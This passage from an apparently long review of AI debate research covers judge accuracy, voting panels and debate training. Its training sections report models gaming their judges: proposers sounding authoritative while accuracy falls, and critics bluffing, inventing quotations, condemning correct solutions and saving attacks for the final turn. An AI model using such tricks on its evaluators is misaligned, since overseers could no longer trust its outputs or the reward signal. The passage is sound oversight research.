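| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise its advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The advantages differ because mainstream judges did so badly in consultancy. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. The contrast between the groups is uncertain, since the test for whether the effect of belief differed between the two protocols gave a p-value of 0.13.

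The two groups of judges also started with almost the same accuracy. Their general views on the pandemic barely predicted whether they judged a specific claim correctly, so the experiment is a weaker test of stubborn false beliefs than its design suggests.

Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. Judges in consultancy would have scored better by giving every answer 50 per cent, which yields a score of 0.25.

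The biggest problem is that the two protocols didn't have the same set of judges. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected. Their initial accuracy was only about 2 points higher, so they did not know much more about the virus, but attentive people may well learn more from an argument. Comparing these 51 people's debates with their own consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

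Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates while playing people with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human judges. It was right in 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters knew its role and 77.3 per cent when they did not, compared with 69.8 per cent when it judged without a role and 70.1 per cent for the human judges. GPT-4o may have learned many of the facts in training, so its scores may reflect that knowledge as well as how well it weighs arguments.

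### People and models on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tried to find questions on which judges would have weak beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten developments in science and technology, including exascale computing and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and gave up when they proved unviable.

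Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Debaters also had to stay consistent with a broader position, such as the claim that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In that debate, one side pointed to Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The study includes 507 human judgments across five conditions, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. About half started with the true broader position and half with the false one. Among the 92 people who judged a single debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four went the other way. With consultancy, accuracy among 80 people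 went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group started below chance, so random guessing afterwards would also have raised its score, to about 50 per cent. A fairer measure is how often people abandoned wrong answers compared with right ones. Debate readers gave up 35 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones. In consultancy, the figures were 41 and 44 per cent, so the consultant's arguments changed many answers without making them more accurate. Debate helped people tell true from false, but 42 per cent of their final answers were still wrong. Debate and consultancy differed by 9 points in final accuracy, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

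Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their results are not good evidence of this. They had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the one after it. After correction for multiple tests, the comparison with guessing has p = 1.0. Carro and colleagues point out that people did about as well on the related question as others did on the original one, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that the two are equal.

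Model judges started from a very different position:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

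Most of these facts had probably appeared in the models' training data, so the models had less to gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by less than 6 percentage points, but this removed 37 per cent of its errors, compared with 28 per cent for people. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since debate did correct at least one model's judgments. Every model in the table was also more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate. For labelling questions like these, asking a good model directly would work better than showing a debate to a lay person.

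The ranking reverses when the answer lies in a story the judge has never seen. Khan and colleagues found that human judges beat model judges in every protocol they tried. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

Each model judge received a prompt to hold either the true or the false broader position, so that some began with mistaken beliefs. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with a false one. The prompt included instructions both to stay in character and to change position if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a false belief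 may simply have been following the first instruction.

### Voting and discussion

A majority vote among several judges can be right more often than any one of them. If each judge is right 61 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 66 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven 73 per cent. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the panel is no more accurate than a single judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that correlated errors reduce a panel's effective diversity, and that its verdicts depend on which families of models its members come from.

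Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study did best when their votes were weighted by confidence, so that one judge who is 90 per cent confident can outvote two who are each 40 per cent confident. Accuracy under this scheme rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Both gains have a corrected p-value of 0.028.

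Carro and colleagues formed the 72 panels of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately, so the panels never met. This is a legitimate way to study voting, but the gain of nearly 20 points exaggerates what voting adds. Individual readers were right about 48 per cent of the time before the debate and 61 per cent afterwards. A majority vote tends to lower accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raise it when they are right more than half the time, so it lowered the starting score and raised the final one. After the debate, weighted voting beat the average individual by about 4 points, and it beat a simple majority in two of the 72 groups.

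Keeping only confident verdicts had a larger effect. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent barely improved accuracy and left only 28 per cent of the verdicts. Designers collecting labels may spend less by discarding low-confidence verdicts than by hiring more judges.

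Discussion did not help human judges. In one condition, two to four judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after the debate, and was 62.2 per cent after the discussion. In another condition, each judge talked to two models, each arguing for one of the answers. Accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be chance. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both conditions.

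Carro and colleagues compared uniform panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with mixed panels drawn from five models. Each panel had three or seven members, with one more holding the true belief than the false one, or the reverse. The members read a debate, gave their own verdicts, and then exchanged arguments over three rounds.

Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = 0.006), while the accuracy of uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. When uniform panels of three had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Most of this drop came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Increasing a panel from three members to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

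Members in the minority were far more likely than others to change their answers. The table shows how often they did so when the panel did not need a consensus:

| Panel | True-belief minority gave up the right answer | False-belief minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three members, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
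| Seven members, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though in panels of three they were more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the claim made for debate that lies are harder to tell than to refute. They also mention the possibility that the models told to hold a false belief held to it more firmly. After they adjusted for confidence, the difference in the three-member panels could have been due to chance (p = 0.22).

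The difference between uniform and mixed panels is clear for seven members (p < 0.001) but not for three (p = 0.21). This difference is consistent with the advice of Voudouris and colleagues to use diverse juries. But the members of mixed panels also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether the models or the profiles caused it. Carro and colleagues did not try voting with mixed panels, which might have kept the benefit of diversity without the pressure to conform.

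### What selecting and training judges can replace

There is little evidence that selecting judges by a test works, although the physics trials did so. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. Their accuracy correlated at 0.25 with scores on a numeracy test, at 0.15 with scores on a formal logic test, and not at all with scores on two other reasoning tests. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy between people. But luck strongly affects a score out of four, so even a good test would have correlated weakly with accuracy here.

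Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a debate without rebuttals. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Reading both sides made people less willing to accept the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Some participants also knew they could earn £6 if a model that imitated their way of asking questions became much more accurate. The offer had no measurable effect on their accuracy, and nobody earned the bonus.

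Selecting judges by their track record is more direct. In the live debates of 2023, a good judge was right about 90 per cent of the time and a weak one about 80 per cent. If a designer gives candidates 20 trial debates and hires those who judge at least 18 correctly, about two thirds of the good judges will pass, but so will about a fifth of the weak ones. More trials would separate them better, but someone has to know the right answer to every trial debate.

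Training judges has the same limitation. Judges can learn from feedback on questions with known answers, but they are needed for questions without known answers. No experiment has yet shown that the skill they learn on the first kind of question carries over to the second.

Experts can help without judging, by writing and checking the answers used to select and train lay judges. Carro and colleagues did not use experts for this. In their study, the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs was marked true, but a specialist might dispute it, depending on what counts as an organ. A lay judge persuaded by that objection would be marked wrong.

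A panel can sometimes replace a more skilled judge. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The panel is then about as accurate as a single judge who is right 90 per cent of the time, but three people have to be paid instead of one. Judges who read the same debate will often make the same mistake, though, especially when the honest debater has left out the decisive evidence. A more skilled judge or a larger panel would still lack that evidence, so the designer needs better debaters or another round.

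## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most of the experiments so far used untrained debaters. Training is a harder test of a protocol because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge, however rare it is at first. Suppose a misleading trick appears in 1 answer in 1,000, and each training update raises its odds by 10% because it persuades the judge. The trick would hardly affect the judge's accuracy with untrained debaters, but after 73 updates about half of all answers would contain it.

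Tricks that win a judge's approval carry over easily from one question to another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, using either a judge's verdicts or an answer key as the reward. Gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems more fully than gains in answer-key scores. The researchers suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while each problem needs different mathematics.

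### The training loop and the answer key

DeepMind's main experiment used reinforcement learning, with a judge's votes as the reward:

1. The model, playing the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, playing the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes out of eight go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
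5. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model towards those that earned more.

The judge stays fixed during training. The researchers use an answer key only to count how many solutions are correct. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is hacking the judge.

They also track how well the judge's verdicts match the key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* and *FN* be the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. Then

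MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores 0. In this invented example, a model solves 70 problems out of 100 both before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 6 | 24 |
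| Proposer's average reward | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Anyone watching only the reward would think that training had gone very well.

### Training against a judge with no opponent

Without a critic, models can readily learn to win a judge's approval without becoming much more accurate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic problems, in 12 pairings with judges that had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62 to 100 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. Using the answer key as the reward instead of the judge's verdict raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could have learned more.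 The smaller model made no measurable progress with either reward.

The wrong solutions can look ordinary. The strongest Qwen judge accepted one that correctly calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Among the Qwen judges, larger ones accepted fewer of the smaller model's wrong answers. Late in training, the smallest judge accepted 99 per cent of them, the middle one 86 per cent and the largest 47 per cent. But two judges from other families, about as large as the best Qwen judge, accepted 76 and 89 per cent. How well a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training predicted these rates better than its size alone, although 12 pairings are too few to establish a rule. A designer can measure that ability with little compute before training anything.

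### Early attempts at training debaters

In autumn 2023, Anthropic reported training versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The debaters gave only opening arguments, without seeing each other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for its answer, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

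Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, so training made the arguments more persuasive. But judges were not clearly more accurate when two strong versions debated than when two weak ones did. Training the judge alongside the debaters, on 1,586 questions with known answers, raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A judge with the same training but no arguments to read stayed at 67 per cent, so the first judge had learned something about assessing arguments.

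In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael improved judge accuracy by training the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. The debaters were Llama 3 8B models that gave two turns of simultaneous speeches, again about stories the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo already trained on verdicts by people. Without that training, it had agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers.

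At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers played the debate out from each one, then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Consultants also became more persuasive, persuading the judge 50 per cent of the time, up from 36, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

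After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a second judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but the consultants' had a correlation of only 0.51, so some of what the consultants had learned worked only on the judge used in their training.

Little of debate's advantage came from replying to the opponent. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent when it read separate speeches for both answers, and 77 per cent with a debate. So seven of the nine points that debate gained over one consultant required no replies. The other two may be due to training, because only the models in the debates had trained against an opponent.

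Arnesen and colleagues also compared three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Debaters trained on the confidence itself beat those trained on its logarithm or its log-odds, each of which won only about 42 per cent of their debates. One possible reason is that log-odds give about the same reward for moving a judge from 98 to 99.9 per cent as for moving one from 50 to 95 per cent. When the reward is the confidence itself, the second change earns about 24 times as much reward as the first, so training concentrates on debates in which the judge is still undecided. This comparison measured which debaters won, and the most persuasive debaters may not be the ones who best help a judge find the truth.

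### Adding a critic

These early studies assigned the answers and tested whether the judge became more accurate. In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, DeepMind's researchers say they care about the proposer's first solution. After training, they discard the critic and any later turns, and use the model to solve problems without a debate.

The problems resembled those in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The debaters started from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

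| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is only about 2 points, and the researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The proposer learned to sound authoritative and imitate other participants, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the answer key for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

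The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but acknowledge that this is too confident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Judge hacking may have taken longer to appear in debate partly because the proposer was learning more slowly. To keep the debates stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Training a model without a critic at the same slower pace would show how much the critic contributed.

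Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters who no longer encountered lies would forget how to expose them. DeepMind's researchers looked for cycles of forgetting and relearning by matching proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. They saw no clear sign of cycling. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40 per cent.

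### A third turn and a weaker judge

In preliminary runs, letting the proposer answer the critique gave no advantage with the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself.

With the weakened judge, the number of turns mattered. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest when it saw only solutions, more slowly when it also saw a critique, and most slowly when it saw a critique and a rebuttal. The proposer's accuracy was lowest with solutions alone and highest with both additions. Three-turn debates with the weakened judge trained a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained in two-turn debates with the standard judge, so the extra turn made up for much of the judge's weakness. Part of this effect could again be due to slower training, since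 only a third of each three-turn batch trained opening solutions.

With the weakened judge, critics bluffed, invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. They did much the same when they faced a rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them. In these runs, rebuttals seem to have helped by exposing false claims, with little sign that they deterred critics from making them.

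### A critic paid to attack

A critic's reward is the share of votes the proposer doesn't get, so it gets almost nothing for confirming a correct solution. One of DeepMind's prompts nevertheless told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and approve correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did, and they quibbled over details whichever prompt they had received.

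The reward also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. Proposers with these instructions started out much less accurate than the others but reached about the same peak accuracy, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. DeepMind's researchers call this a mild test, since a model with bad habits from earlier training might be harder to correct than one with a bad prompt. Still, a designer who asks for honesty in the prompt but rewards something else should expect training to produce the rewarded behavior.

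When critiques had no length limit, they grew longer, critics won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If a judge rejects every solution, correct and incorrect solutions get the same reward, so the proposer can't learn from it. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this collapse, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers believe that without some such restriction, debate training probably produces judge hacking by default.

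They are willing to let the critic lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who defends a client whether or not the client is guilty. Their aim is weaker than that of Irving and colleagues, who wanted honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment in which Qwen3-30B models debated solutions to competition mathematics problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained with the answer key. Meanwhile, critics learned to condemn every solution in emotive terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to approve of the solution at first and attack it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single run,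 and the differences between protocols largely disappeared when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate training, points out that a proposer can improve as long as the reward favours correct solutions consistently enough. This can explain how the proposer improved while the verdicts got worse. Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 1 per cent of wrong ones. It rejects nearly everything, but a correct solution still receives ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The same judge would be useless for labelling a dataset or checking a model in use, because it rejects nine in ten correct solutions.

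### A fixed critic or a trained one

The critic in these experiments learned alongside the proposer. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment published a study of whether this is necessary. Its researchers simulated training without changing any model. For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and kept the one the judge scored highest.

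Raising *n* imitates stronger training. The chance of choosing the highest-scoring solution is 1 − (49/50)ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for *n* = 1, 18 per cent for *n* = 10 and 33 per cent for *n* = 20. The researchers could strengthen the critic in the same way, by selecting the critiques that harmed the proposer most.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 without private reasoning, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered in one word. There were 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong but sometimes got them right. They covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. The results differed by task:

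| Task | Selecting solutions without a critic | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose | Reversed the fall | Raised accuracy further |
| Puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Raised accuracy | Raised accuracy further |
| Lean proofs | Signs of judge hacking | Reduced the hacking | Lowered accuracy |

On programming and puzzles, debate did better than giving the proposer the extra text to think, but on Lean proofs it did worse.

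Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals produced no measurable benefit on any of the three tasks. The researchers consider this inconclusive because their method becomes noisier as selection gets stronger and could have missed a small benefit. In a follow-up analysis posted in the comments, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique from the same number usually helped little.

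One of the programming examples shows how a stronger critique can persuade the judge without being sound. A walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and moves at random until it has visited both ends. The proposer's formula gives an average of 6 steps. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and failed to refute the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being right. A stronger critique put the average at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, because the first step reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average. The critic was right that the formula fails, but the judge did not notice that the number given as proof was also wrong.

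Other evidence favours a critic that learns. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic. *RLAC* (2025) trained a critic together with a model that wrote code, and an external validator checked the flaws the critic alleged. The code passed 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent when the critic stayed fixed. The fixed critic kept proposing minor variations of the same tests, which the coding model learned to get past without fixing its bugs. Choosing the best of 20 solutions doesn't let a proposer learn a critic's habits, which may be why a fixed critic was good enough for Arcadia Alignment.

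Rewarding a critic through a validator, as in *RLAC*, may also work better than rewarding it with a share of the judge's votes, because the critic cannot earn anything by bluffing. This works only for claims that something other than the judge can test. DeepMind instead rewarded a critic whenever the judge's verdict matched the answer key, but that critic learned slowly. Another critic, rewarded for classifying solutions, learned to do so well, so the obstacle was probably convincing that judge.

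### When the reward teaches nothing

A model that hacks its judge is learning from its reward, but *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that models can learn very little from a reward that closely follows the theory. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into sub-claims and an estimator gives each a probability. The questions came from QuALITY, and more capable models judged the final sub-claims.

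The estimator's penalty on each sub-claim was its Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The prover earned reward for reaching correct final answers and for finding sub-claims on which the estimator was badly wrong. Neither improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60 per cent, many of its probabilities stayed near 50 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The theory describes how the players behave once each has found its best response, but doesn't guarantee that training will find those responses. In their runs, the prover wrote sub-claims that were barely related to the original question, which made the rulings on them noisy. The estimator could learn little from these rulings, so the prover's rewards had little to do with the quality of its arguments.

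Noisy rulings weaken the reward. If rulings on true sub-claims are right only 60 per cent of the time, the estimator gets its best expected score by giving even an obviously true sub-claim a probability of 0.6. The scoring rule is working properly, but it rewards the estimator for predicting the rulings instead of the truth.

The experiment is weak evidence about what the protocol would do if training worked, because the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In the main setup, the prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or at most 20 times in 100 iterations. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but they are also small, and the largest needed four days for 120 iterations. Guan and Hou regard the failure as structural, though they also list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes. They did not test the protocol against obfuscated arguments, the problem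 it was designed to solve.

### Why rebuttals might help in training

Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts on untrained models' debates. Similarly, DeepMind's standard judge gained nothing from a third turn, even in training. But DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit, as did Arcadia Alignment's judge on two of its three tasks, and these results need explaining.

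The judge's strength probably explains part of the difference. In the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues' judges usually did some checking themselves, and a judge who can check a critique needs the proposer's reply less. DeepMind's weakened judge and Arcadia Alignment's one-word judge could check little or nothing. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the weaker judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments became less accurate after the second round, and when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming problems, the results hardly changed.

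The critic's behaviour may matter more. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with the proposer and didn't reward them for misleading anyone, so rebuttals had few false accusations to correct. DeepMind's critics learned from their reward to attack correct solutions, and Arcadia Alignment instructed its critics not to concede. A proposer with a correct solution can usefully reply to a false attack. If this is right, rebuttals are more valuable the more strongly a protocol pushes critics to attack.

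The task matters too. On Lean proofs, rebuttals increased approval of the proposer but made it less accurate. A judge can follow a program on a small input but may find it harder to tell whether a step in a formal proof works, so a confident defence of a bad proof could succeed.

The studies also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues counted correct verdicts, whereas DeepMind measured how well the proposer solved problems after many updates. Rebuttals that change only a few verdicts in a hundred could still matter in training if those verdicts would otherwise have rewarded a trick. Elasky and colleagues say their results do not settle how useful rebuttals are in training.

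Researchers could directly test why rebuttals help by saving copies of the debaters from the beginning and end of a training run, then having a strong and a weak judge rule on their debates with and without the rebuttals. If rebuttals helped only with debaters from the end of training, the likely reason would be the critic's learned behaviour. If they helped the weak judge with debaters from both stages, the likely reason would be that judge's weakness. Researchers could then repeat the comparison in training runs on tasks without a clear right answer, with judges who ask questions, and with cross-examination.
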